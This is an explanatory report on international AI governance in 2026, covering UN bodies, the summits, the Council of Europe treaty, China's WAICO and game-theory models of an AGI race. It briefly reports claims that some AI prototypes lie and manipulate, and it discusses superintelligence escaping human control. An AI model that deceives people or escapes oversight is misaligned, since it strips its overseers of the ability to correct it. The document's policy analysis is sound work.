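# Proposals for international governance of AI, and the case for coordinating before AGI

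## What international AI governance is and what exists today

International AI governance is the attempt by states to manage artificial intelligence together, through treaties, organisations, common standards and regular meetings, in addition to what each does domestically. Political scientists use the word *regime* for the rules, organisations and procedures by which states jointly govern a subject, such as nuclear power or civil aviation. AI has the beginnings of a regime: a scientific panel and an annual conference at the United Nations, a series of summits that Britain started in 2023, and a human-rights treaty that is not yet in force. Governments, scientists and campaigners have proposed much more, up to a worldwide ban on the most powerful systems.

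The proposals use several of the same terms. *Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people, and *superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. *Compute* is the computing power used to train or run AI, measured in operations (FLOP) or in chips. Treaty designers are interested in compute because inspectors could count chips and data centres, whereas a finished model is a file that anyone who has it can copy. *Verification* means checking that a state is keeping an agreement, using methods its rivals accept rather than relying on the government's own assurance.

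In late 2026 the strongest publicly available models come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the best Chinese models are some months behind. Frontier models now work as agents that take a goal from a user, plan the steps and carry them out. They often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, but they are not yet AGI in the sense above, since they still fail at plenty of work that a competent professional would complete. According to a UN report summarised in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a Brookings Institution briefing, the size of software task that agents can manage is doubling roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling them lag. The US and Chinese governments matter far more than the other 190 or so. According to the same UN report,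 the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. In 2025 American institutions produced 59 notable AI models, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13, a Costa Rican co-chair told delegates at a UN session in July 2026 (United Nations, *Thematic discussion 3*, unofficial transcript).

### The jobs an international body can do

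States can govern AI across borders without creating new institutions. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review from the Institute for Law and AI, lists the alternatives. A country with a large market or control over the chip supply can regulate at home in ways that affect other countries. Lawyers can apply existing international law to AI, or existing agencies can expand their mandates to cover it. The review focuses mainly on new organisations, however, and groups 49 proposals for them into seven models based on what the organisation would do.

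| Job | What a body of this kind does | A familiar example from another field |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus | Sums up what researchers know, without telling governments what to do | The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) |
| Political consensus and norms | Brings governments together to agree on a response or an informal standard | The G7 group of rich democracies |
| Coordination of policy and regulation | Brings national rules into line with one another | The International Maritime Organization, whose ship-safety rules states write into their own law |
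| Enforcement of standards or restrictions | Checks whether states comply and responds when they do not | The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear material |
| Stabilisation and emergency response | Prepares for crises and helps to manage them | The World Health Organization during an epidemic |
| Joint research | Pools money and scientists in a common laboratory | CERN, the European particle-physics centre |
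| Distribution of benefits or access | Gets a technology to countries that could not afford it | Gavi, which helps poorer countries obtain vaccines |

These jobs require very different commitments from governments. A government can receive a scientific report and ignore it. Agreeing to inspections is much harder, because inspectors need the right to enter a company's data centre and there must be some response if the state refuses to let them in. One organisation can do two of these jobs, as the IAEA does by both promoting and inspecting civilian nuclear technology.

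The review also cautions that proposals modelled on older bodies, such as an agency from the 1950s, may underestimate how much international practice has changed. States have for some years preferred to extend existing norms and adapt existing institutions, and the United States has moved from treaties towards non-binding agreements.

### The UN Panel and the Global Dialogue

An advisory group to UN Secretary-General António Guterres recommended new institutions in its report *Governing AI for Humanity*. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes how the report led to two new bodies. The UN General Assembly established both on 26 August 2025 through resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities*, and limited them to non-military AI. Diplomats discuss autonomous weapons in a separate UN forum.

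The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, none may be a UN employee, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. They must give the UN one summary report a year, which has to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The General Assembly appointed them by vote in February 2026, for terms that run to 11 February 2029, according to Minkara, on a page of the UN's information centre in Washington. The United States objected, and its representative complained that the selection had not been transparent, according to the Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper. She also said, "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies," though the panel has no such authority.

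The Panel, co-chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, presented its first report in July 2026. Much of the report discusses the problem that policymakers need evidence before they act, but by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late. Tanner and colleagues note that the co-chairs still declined to recommend any policy, arguing that recommendations would politicise the evidence.

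That restraint follows the IPCC, though some scholars had already doubted that the IPCC model would transfer to AI. *International AI Institutions* includes two of their objections. Roberts pointed out that almost two decades of multilateral scientific assessments preceded the IPCC. The AI Panel had less than five months between its appointment and its first report. Bak-Coleman and others argued that climate scientists have rich data, while researchers on digital technology often cannot get the data that companies hold. The objection about data looks more serious for frontier AI. Resolution 79/325 asks the Panel to synthesise existing research and gives it no right to see developers' models or records, so the Panel relies on what companies choose to publish and what outsiders can find out.

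The other UN body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is a conference of up to two days a year, open to companies, researchers and civil society as well as governments. Its two co-chairs write a summary afterwards. Nobody signs anything. The first session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. (Tanner and colleagues put the number of states at 193, which is the UN's whole membership and probably the number invited.)

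Consultations before the session drew over 1,500 written submissions and revealed a disagreement that recurs throughout debates about AI governance. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, meaning helping poorer countries get the computing power, skills and institutions they lack, while most other groups put safety first. A government with no frontier AI company of its own has good reason to worry more about missing out on AI than about losing control of it.

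Opinions of the Dialogue vary with what people wanted from it. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technology, told delegates that it was "not a top-down platform" and presented this as a merit, since countries could use it to learn from one another and make their different national rules compatible. Critics at the Global Network Initiative write in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that it "remains exactly that: a dialogue", with unclear routes to action and little attention to AI in war or domestic surveillance. However, the UN at least gives a seat to the 118 countries, mainly in the Global South, that by the Panel's count have no meaningful part in the main discussions of AI governance.

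The second session is due in New York in May 2027. Its co-chairs are to consult governments on "common understandings on priority areas", which is the closest thing to a negotiation in the resolution. The General Assembly may then decide whether either body continues under its present terms.

### The summits

Britain convened the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks, including the point at which they would judge a risk intolerable. The Paris summit in February 2025 was renamed the AI Action Summit and put more emphasis on investment. The United States and Britain declined to sign its closing statement. India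 hosted the next summit in February 2026.

The summits produced declarations and voluntary promises. A company that breaks its Seoul promise may be embarrassed, but it doesn't violate international law. Two side projects of the summits have been more durable. One is an international scientific report on AI safety, which Bengio also chairs, and the other is a network of government institutes that test models, usually by agreement with the developers.

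The G7's Hiroshima AI Process, which began in 2023, produced a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers and later a framework for reporting on how they follow it. Officials updated the framework in May 2026. G7 leaders met a month later at Évian in France, where they had lunch with executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other companies. The leaders' texts from the summit did not mention the Hiroshima process.

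### The Council of Europe convention

The only binding treaty of general scope on AI is the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, which aims to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024 (Council of Europe, 2024). The Council of Europe is a human-rights organisation of 46 states and is separate from the European Union.

The parties commit to keeping AI consistent with human rights. People whose rights an AI system significantly affects must get enough information to contest its decisions, and a way to complain. Governments must assess risks and, where appropriate, require testing before first use. These duties apply in full to public authorities and to companies acting for them. Each party chooses its own method for the rest of the private sector. Norway has said it will apply the convention's principles to companies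 directly, while Ukraine has said it will take "other appropriate measures".

The exemptions matter more for frontier AI. The convention does not cover national defence, and parties do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also exempts research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This exemption would mostly cover a company that trains a model more powerful than any before it but has not yet offered it to anyone. GPPi, a Berlin think tank, judges in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026) that the compromises on companies and national security will probably weaken the treaty. It also notes that China took no part in the negotiations.

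Each party enforces the treaty within its own country. It appoints its own overseer and reports on its activities to a Conference of the Parties within two years of joining. The Conference can make recommendations, and parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means. Each party must also consider whether to ban certain uses of AI, which a Council of Europe brochure describes as "red lines". Each government decides its own red lines under the treaty, whereas in most proposals for frontier AI a red line is something all the parties agree must never be built or allowed.

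A state signs a treaty to signal that it intends to join, but is bound only once it ratifies. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, an entry in a Dutch government database, lists twenty states and the European Union as signatories to the convention, including the United States, Britain and Japan. The EU ratified on 15 May 2026. On 28 October, Bosnia and Herzegovina became the first state to ratify (Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026)), though commentators still write that none has. The Council of Europe's list for November shows no further ratifications up to the 9th.

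The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. Bosnia and the EU have ratified it, but only Bosnia's ratification counts towards the three, because the EU is not a member state. EU countries such as France and Germany will not ratify soon, because the Council of the European Union decided in Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080 (2026) that only the Union should become a party. Its 27 countries might join later if the Union fails to get 27 votes in the Conference. For now, the other two member-state ratifications must come from the Council of Europe's 19 non-EU states, of which 15 have signed. Even if enough states ratified this December, the treaty would not take effect until 1 April 2027.

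### Who can inspect or stop a frontier project

As of December 2026, no worldwide body has the authority to enter a frontier developer's data centre, demand its records or order it to stop training a model. In Shanghai in July, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the newest organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Chinese officials present it as a platform for cooperation on innovation.

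Only individual governments and, in Europe, the EU can impose binding rules on AI companies. The EU's AI Act governs the AI systems that companies sell or use in the EU, except those used only for national security. In the United States, home of the three leading developers, President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 that invites companies to give the federal government up to 30 days' access to certain frontier models before release. The order explicitly creates no mandatory licence or permit. Neither arrangement gives the United States or China a way to check what the other's laboratories are doing.

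Guterres asked the Geneva meeting for common baselines for frontier systems and methods of verifying them. The next day the Costa Rican co-chair told delegates that the world "does not need more AI principles" but a common way to prove that people are applying them. Neither the Panel nor the Dialogue has the power to provide such a method. A company in one country can therefore train a system whose effects would reach everyone, and a rival government has no agreed way to find out about it. That government has to rely on the company's announcements and its own spies. The proposals for inspectorates, joint laboratories and treaties are attempts to fill that gap.

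## The argument that people must coordinate before building AGI

Many of those proposals depend on the claim that people should agree on how to restrain one another before anyone builds AGI, because afterwards they may no longer be able to. Those who argue for coordinating first include the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari, the Chinese AI researcher Zeng Yi, and Jerome Glenn, who runs the Millennium Project, a think tank in Washington. These three differ on how much people must settle first.

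### The paradox of trust

In *AI and the Paradox of Trust*, a talk he gave in Beijing in March 2025, Harari describes asking people who lead AI development two questions. He first asks why they are moving so fast despite the risks. Almost all of them answer that they would prefer to be careful, but if they slow down and their competitors don't, the most ruthless people will win. He then asks whether they could trust the superintelligent AI they are developing, and the same people say they could.

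Harari calls this a paradox because people have far more reason to trust one another than to trust AI. They have thousands of years' experience of human psychology and of the forces that keep power in check. Their ancestors trusted nobody outside bands of a few dozen, but people now rely on strangers to grow their food and invent their medicines. Their experience of AI is limited to early prototypes, some of which already lie and manipulate. Harari doesn't think careful design can guarantee that AI is trustworthy either, because he defines an AI as a machine that can learn and change by itself, so it may stop behaving as its designers intended.

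The evidence for the paradox is weak. Harari has named companies whose staff he asked, but not the people. Keio University X Dignity Center's *Special Talk Event with Prof. Yuval Noah Harari* (2025), an account of a talk in Tokyo the same month, lists the companies as OpenAI, Microsoft, Tencent and Baidu. The two answers he reports are also consistent with each other. A developer decides how to train its own AI and has no such influence over a competitor, so it could reasonably expect the AI to be more reliable. Whether that expectation is correct depends on how well the training works. Harari's argument is stronger on this point, since nobody has shown that current methods would control a system far more capable than its makers.

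Yuval Noah Harari does not want to stop AI altogether. In London in October 2026, he said that people should use existing systems in medicine and transport but should not race to superintelligence (The Nerve, *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI*, edited transcript, 2026). He thought people were still in control, and that nobody knew how long they had to act.

### Zeng on going slowly, Glenn on starting now

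In an interview published as China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), Zeng, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, argued that someone might build the first superintelligence without international cooperation, but that making it safe for everybody would take global collaboration. A developer racing ahead alone could therefore build superintelligence without making it safe. Zeng thinks it better to "slow down a bit", and says developers should not relax safety measures for fear of making a model less capable. He also expects today's main way of instilling human values, training a model on people's judgements of its answers, to fail for superintelligence.

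Zeng and Harari disagree about what a safe system would be like. Zeng would like a superintelligence to develop empathy and altruism on its own, whereas Harari regards an AI's ability to change itself as a reason not to trust it. Zeng also expects superintelligence to be conscious, but his case for going slowly doesn't depend on that, because an unconscious system with the wrong goals could do just as much harm. He has since co-led a report in which Chinese and foreign scientists propose a safety framework centred on the UN.

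Glenn (2026), who chairs a panel on AGI for a council of former presidents of the UN General Assembly, is more concerned with how long agreement takes. He argues that governments have to start now because AGI will be so hard to govern, and that national licensing systems and a UN agency must be in place before anyone releases AGI on the internet. He also wants a UN convention with red lines, and an observatory to warn governments about progress towards AGI.

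He also explains how well-meaning people can end up in a race. Company A thinks it is more responsible than company B, so it feels a duty to reach AGI first. Companies B, C and D each think the same about themselves, and all of them may cut corners to keep a less responsible company from winning.

Glenn takes hope from the Cold War, when shared fear of nuclear war led to agreements on managing the arms race. The precedent fits only partly, because governments had more than twenty years to learn to live with nuclear weapons before they agreed on who could have them. The United States used the weapons in 1945, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty dates from 1968. Glenn worries that governments would not have that long with AGI.

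### The steps of the argument

Put together, the case runs roughly as follows:

1. Companies and governments are racing towards AGI because each fears what will happen if a rival gets there first.
2. Racers take less care than they would if they could rely on their rivals to take care too.
3. Nobody yet knows how to make sure that a superintelligent system will do what people want.
4. A serious mistake may be permanent, because people could lose the power to correct it.
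5. One country could build such a system alone, but it cannot make the others build theirs safely.
6. Agreements that restrain everyone take years to make.
7. Therefore people should make those agreements before anyone builds AGI.

The argument depends mainly on the claims that nobody can guarantee control of AGI and that a mistake may be permanent. If people could correct their mistakes, governments could write the rules after the first accidents, as they have with many other technologies. *Can U.S. and China Rebuild Trust on AI?* (Xiao, 2025) quotes the *New York Times* columnist Thomas Friedman, who gives another reason not to wait. He wrote that if AGI arrives without common standards of trust, the United States and China "will not be able to do anything together". Each would have reason to suspect any product that contained the other's AI.

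The strong version of the conclusion is that people must resolve their own conflicts before building AGI. Harari said in Tokyo that the world's biggest crisis was distrust between humans, not AI. In a podcast interview, *Yuval Noah Harari on trust, the dangers of AI, power, and revolutions* (2025), he said that if a tycoon behaves in an untrustworthy way and sees the world as only a power struggle, "there is no way that he can produce a trustworthy AI". South Asia Foresight Network's *A Race Against Time* applies the idea to countries and argues that AGI built in a divided world will reflect that world.

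The weak version of the argument requires rivals to agree only on some rules for AI, even if they still dislike each other. Glenn and Zeng ask only for this. David Wood, a futurist who conducted some of the interviews for Glenn's research, recommends in *The biggest blockages to successful governance of advanced AI* (2025) starting with simple agreements among a few countries. He also recommends "trust and verify", with independent monitors and tamper-proof ways of shutting systems down remotely.

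The strong version is harder to defend. A cynical builder may well train an AI to serve his own ends, so it matters who builds it, but a trustworthy builder would not necessarily get a trustworthy AI. Two governments that trusted each other completely could still build an AI that neither could control. Harari himself sometimes makes a weaker claim, as when he told his Tokyo audience that there was still time to build "enough trust among humans to bring AI under control".

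### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models mathematically the claim that rivalry makes developers careless. In the model, *n* teams race to build the first AI. Each team has a fixed capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

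A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the *enmity* between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Glenn's company A could have a high *e* without hating B, if it expected B to misuse a working AI. A team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a number μ. When μ is large, capability decides most races, so a team gains little by skimping on safety.

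Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *s* to it and losing to a rival is worth *s*(1 − *e*), a difference of *se*, so it gains ε*se*/μ. But it had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has only added to the danger, at a cost of ε/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when *s* = μ/(*en*). No team then has a reason to change its safety level, a situation that game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. Safety falls as the teams become more numerous or more hostile. (If μ is at least *en*, every team chooses complete safety.)

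If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety level depends on the size of its lead, Δ. The runner-up can overtake only by setting its safety level more than Δ below the leader's. The leader therefore cuts its own safety just far enough that this gamble is no longer worthwhile for the runner-up, which happens at *s* = Δ/*e*. The leader takes less care when its lead is narrow. With Δ = 0.2 and *e* = 1, the chance of disaster is 80%.

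There is also a case in between, in which each team knows only its own capability. Weak teams then gamble and strong ones take more care, so a disaster is likely only if all the teams happen to be weak. With μ set at 2, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
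|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More information about rivals can therefore make a race more dangerous. When skill matters little and enmity is low, however, the race is safer if teams know everything than if each knows only about itself. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research was close to the case of complete ignorance, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. That no longer describes the leading companies, which publish test results with each new model and can see roughly how far apart they are.

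An inspectorate that reported only how capable each side's systems were could make things worse, unless an agreement already limited how the two sides used that information. But Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy makes agreements harder to reach. They recommend reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects, and add that teams could agree to take more care than they would at equilibrium.

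"Friendly teams make friendly AIs," they conclude. This holds in the model because any team can make its AI safe by taking enough care. If nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe, even a single team with no rivals could cause a disaster, though it would have more time to find out how than it would in a race.

### When trust is enough and when it isn't

A simpler example with two states shows what kind of agreement they would need. Each state either *paces*, developing AI slowly within agreed limits, or *races*. The numbers are invented and give the payoff to the state making the choice. Its rival faces the same payoffs.

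| Outcome for the state making the choice | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Both pace | 6 | 6 |
| It races alone | 8 | 0 |
| It paces alone | −2 | −10 |
| Both race | 0 | −7 |

In case A, the winner of the race gets a powerful AI that it can control. Racing brings a state 8 instead of 6 if its rival paces, and 0 instead of −2 if its rival races. Each state therefore does better by racing whatever the other does, and both end up with 0 although both would prefer 6. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*. Trust alone does not solve it, because a state that was certain of its rival's restraint would still race, so the states need enforcement. Any penalty worth more than 2 would make pacing the better choice, but if inspectors caught only half of all violations, the penalty would have to exceed 4.

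In case B the danger is greater and both states share it, because even the winner may lose control of what it has built. If its rival paces, a state now does better by pacing too (6 against 0), but if its rival races, it still does better by racing (−7 against −10). Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*, after hunters who can catch a stag together but may each chase a hare instead if they doubt the others.

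Assurance that the rival will pace can be enough to make pacing the better choice here. If *p* is the chance that the rival paces, pacing is worth 6*p* − 10(1 − *p*) on average and racing is worth −7(1 − *p*), so pacing is better whenever *p* is above one third. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who helped design the race model, described this kind of shared danger in a remark quoted by the University of Turku: "if it goes badly, we're all doomed".

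Harari's two questions don't reveal which case developers think they are in, because in either case they could truthfully say that they would like everyone to slow down and that they can't slow down alone. To find out, he would have to ask whether they would still race if they were certain their rivals had slowed down.

Two governments may also disagree about which case they face. A government that believes it is in case A will race whatever the other does. The other may believe it is in case B, but if it expects its rival to race, it does better to race too. One government that doubts the danger is therefore enough to start a race. This gives the UN's scientific panel some practical importance.

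The example is much simpler than reality. Real governments can choose among many speeds, are unsure of the payoffs and cannot easily see what the other side is doing. Companies make many of the decisions, and a third country might race while the other two pace. The example also has only one round. If the states faced the same choice repeatedly, each could threaten to race in every later round if the other cheated. In case A, that threat would deter cheating as long as the chance of another round always stayed above one in four. But if one state reached superintelligence alone, there might not be another round.

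### If conflict never ends, or if AI can help

One objection is that people may never settle their conflicts. Requiring them to do so before building AGI would then amount to a permanent ban, and anyone who ignored it would get AGI first. Harari replies that people need more trust but not perfect trust, and that they have been learning to build it for thousands of years.

His best example supports the weak version, because people who eat food grown by strangers also rely on inspectors, courts and the grower's wish to sell to them again. The Cold War supports it too, since the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their weapons while remaining enemies. The objection therefore defeats only the strong version. Rules for AI may still be out of reach. Harari himself said in Tokyo that he felt the possibility of a global agreement had "evaporated" since the last US election.

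The other objection is that AI may be better than people at arranging cooperation, so people should build it first and ask for its help. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes a general form of this objection and then answers it. On this view, other preparations will not matter if superintelligence escapes human control, and if it does what people want, they can use it to solve their remaining problems, so the only urgent work is making it safe.

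Proponents of this argument take seriously the possibility that AI could help rivals cooperate. Rivals often miss a good deal because reaching it would require one of them to reveal a secret that would weaken its position. AI delegates could exchange such secrets, work out a deal, report only the terms and forget everything else. New kinds of monitoring might also let states check compliance with a treaty without exposing their other activities.

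But MacAskill and Moorhouse do not think governments can leave everything until then. A small group might use AI well short of superintelligence to seize power, and would then control the superintelligence that everyone else had hoped to consult. New treaties can take years to negotiate, and better AI wouldn't necessarily shorten that by much. Some bargains are also possible only while nobody knows who will win, because the winner would have no reason to offer them. The United States and China could each promise to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits if it reached superintelligence first. Both might prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of all of it.

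A promise of that kind is worth little if the winner can break it. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such promises credible is very challenging, and suggest that AI could help. But states would have to make the deal before superintelligence arrives, and the AI tools may not be ready by then.

AI diplomats also raise Harari's paradox again. If the United States and China let a single American or Chinese model broker a deal, one side would have to trust a system that its rival had built. If each side sent its own model, both would need a way to check that neither model was lying or keeping information it had promised to delete. Meanwhile, governments could use existing AI to draft agreements and look for terms that both sides might accept, which is consistent with Harari's advice to use the systems people already have without racing to superintelligence.

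Someone can accept that certain agreements must come early without accepting that AI development should wait for them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests several ways to slow the period in which AI rapidly speeds up research. One is to start that period sooner, so that developers have less room for sudden improvement later and governments have longer to react. Zeng has much the same worry but would rather go slowly from the outset.

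## China's official proposals and the World AI Cooperation Organization

Unlike Zeng, the Chinese government has not officially proposed that developers slow down. Since 2023 it has called for international governance of AI mainly so that more countries can build and use AI. The main result of this effort so far is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which has a founding treaty and 38 founding members. Most other international AI organisations are still only proposals.

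### From the 2023 Initiative to a treaty

President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, at a forum for countries in the Belt and Road, China's programme of building infrastructure abroad. Two of the initiative's principles led towards WAICO, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), a briefing from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. One is respect for each state's sovereignty over how it uses AI. The other is that countries should develop AI as a global public good within the UN framework, so that poorer ones can catch up.

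The Initiative also asked for a bigger say for developing countries and for talks at the UN about an institution to govern AI. It opposed exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development, and unilateral measures that disrupt the supply chain. American controls on chip exports were the obvious target. On safety, it called for testing according to the level of risk and asked developers to make sure that AI always remains under human control.

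Premier Li Qiang proposed the organisation on 26 July 2025 in a speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Li warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. The government published its Global AI Governance Action Plan the same day. Most of the plan's 13 points are about development, including digital infrastructure, data, industrial uses, open-source software and training for poorer countries. The point on safety covers risk assessment, research into making models easier to interpret, and ways for countries to share information about threats.

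Chinese leaders then promoted the organisation abroad. Xi attended a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in South Korea in November 2025, which Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) includes in its account of the preparations. In June 2026 officials said at a press conference that they were speeding up the work. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026), 29 countries signed the agreement on 16 July, with UN Secretary-General Guterres in the audience.

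WAICO went from proposal to signature in ten days less than a year. That is quick for a treaty, and it is some evidence against the claim that international agreements on AI must take many years. But the treaty requires very little of governments, which makes quick agreement easier.

### The case in China's own terms

Xi opened the 2026 conference the day after the signing with four questions, printed in People's Daily (2026): how people should live with machines that have begun to think, how they can stay safe when algorithms take part in decisions, how governance can keep up when technology challenges ethics, and how everyone can benefit when the gap between countries keeps growing. His first recommendation was openness, including open-source models and shared research. In remarks carried by Botswana Daily News' *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*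 (2026), he described WAICO as China's response to "the call of the Global South", meaning the developing countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America.

The case for WAICO rests partly on giving countries an equal say. A few rich countries have dominated the main discussions of AI governance, and most of the world has had to accept their decisions. The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) describes the alternative as governance by "extensive consultation and joint contribution for shared benefit". Any state may apply for a seat in WAICO, and Laos's vote would count as much as China's.

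Access is the more practical attraction. Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance* lists training, research partnerships and shared open-source models among the offerings. A government without an AI company can download an open model, run it on its own machines and adapt it to local languages, and the developer cannot later revoke access. The best open models come from Chinese companies, so China can promise such models more credibly than it could promise cheap access to advanced chips, which it lacks.

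All of this suits China. Open models spread Chinese technology, and a norm against technology blockades would undercut the export controls that limit China's own laboratories. Xu (2025), a Beijing commentator writing for CGTN, called the proposal a "geopolitical signal". The arguments could still be right. For example, a ministry in Zambia that needs to translate medical advice benefits from a free model whatever the supplying country's motives.

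These principles are hard to reconcile with controlling dangerous AI. Once a developer has published a model, nobody can recall it, and users can train away its safeguards. Governments that treated open release as good in itself would need an exception for models that were too dangerous to publish, and someone would have to decide which those were. Sovereignty raises a similar difficulty, because the principle is meant to keep out outsiders such as data centre inspectors. States can consent to inspection, as they do for nuclear material, but a government that wanted to refuse could cite the 2023 Initiative.

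### What the agreement contains

Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean in Greece, has gone through the main articles in a commentary.

Article 2 sets out four purposes. WAICO is to promote human-centred AI that is available to all, to expand cooperation in a fair and non-discriminatory environment, to make AI more accessible to countries that lack it, and to address the technology's risks collectively. Article 3 restricts the organisation to civilian AI and gives it a list of functions:

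- matching members that need something with members that can supply it;
- cooperating on capacity-building;
- aligning members' AI strategies, governance rules and technical standards;
- encouraging joint science and open-source development;
- promoting global governance in step with the UN;
- working with other international organisations.

Articles 5 to 7 create a Council, which makes decisions, and a Secretariat, which carries them out. The Council meets in plenary session every year and elects its chair, taking geographical balance into account. It can set up subsidiary bodies. The agreement does not define the chair's powers, so the Council will presumably define them in its rules of procedure.

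Under Article 9, WAICO's members pay annual contributions on a scale based on their classes in the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency that coordinates the world's post. The Council may adjust these contributions for a country's level of development and ability to pay. WAICO may also earn revenue from projects, and it may accept money from other governments, companies and individuals if the Council approves and the gift does not distort the organisation's purposes. An AI company could therefore help to fund a body that discusses the rules for AI companies. These conditions are the only safeguard against this that Magliveras mentions, and the Council would decide whether a gift meets them.

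Article 10 opens membership to every state, and the only criterion is the Council's approval. The agreement takes effect after only three ratifications under Article 15. A member can leave under Article 17 by giving at least a year's written notice, but must still pay what it owes.

A member's clearest obligations are to pay its share and to give notice before it leaves. One of WAICO's functions is to align rules and standards, but none of the articles Magliveras describes requires members to adopt what the Council agrees. An international organisation can generally bind its members only if its founding treaty gives it that power. Magliveras imagines WAICO issuing binding principles without a further treaty, but he cites no article that would allow it to.

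His account of the agreement does not mention frontier models, inspection or the loss of human control over AI. He also reports no duty to disclose or limit large training runs. On risk, the agreement refers to "safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy AI", a phrase that almost any government could accept. The non-binding 2023 Initiative had at least called for testing by risk level and permanent human control. The agreement is also limited to civilian AI, so a state could avoid it by putting its most dangerous project under its defence ministry.

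Some Chinese scholars want WAICO to do far more. In *Should AI Be Organized?* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026), published eight days after the signing, Jianyun Huang of Sun Yat-sen University argues that it should have binding safety standards and the authority to monitor compliance. Huang would begin with a general convention and add protocols later, so that obligations could grow as states agreed on more. The design also includes a shared pool of computing power, a fund for transferring technology, a facility for evaluating frontier models, and an advisory council where developers and affected communities would have an equal voice with governments.

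Huang's article hardly discusses the text that 29 governments had just signed. That text outlines the access half of the design but contains very little of the safety half. Huang's step-by-step approach would allow for this gap, but the countries would still have to negotiate the protocols, and they would be doing so without the United States.

### How the Council votes

Under Article 7, members normally decide by consensus. If they cannot reach it "after every effort has been exhausted", a proposal passes with two thirds of the members "present and voting". At least two thirds of all members must attend for the session to be valid. The figures below assume one vote per member.

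| Members | Needed for a quorum | Votes to pass if only a quorum attends | Votes to pass if everyone attends | Votes to block if everyone attends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 | 10 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 | 13 |

With 29 members, at least 20 must attend to meet the two-thirds requirement, and two thirds of those 20 means 14 votes in favour. Magliveras puts the figure at 13, and says that in an organisation of three members, with two attending, a single vote could pass a decision. If everyone attending votes, both figures fall short of two thirds, because 13 out of 20 is 65% and one out of two is half.

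His figures are correct if one member present abstains. "Present and voting" usually excludes abstentions, so with 20 members present and one abstaining, 13 of the remaining 19 votes are enough. With two present and one abstaining, one vote is enough. More abstentions would lower the number further, unless the Council's rules of procedure prevent it.

Even without abstentions, if only 26 of the 38 members attended, 18 could make a decision for all 38. In a full session, 13 could block a decision, including the admission of a new member. Magliveras reports no veto for China, and in an organisation of three members, the other two could outvote it. China will probably still have more influence than its single vote suggests, since it is the host and the only member with AI developers near the frontier.

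### Who has joined, and whether the agreement is in force

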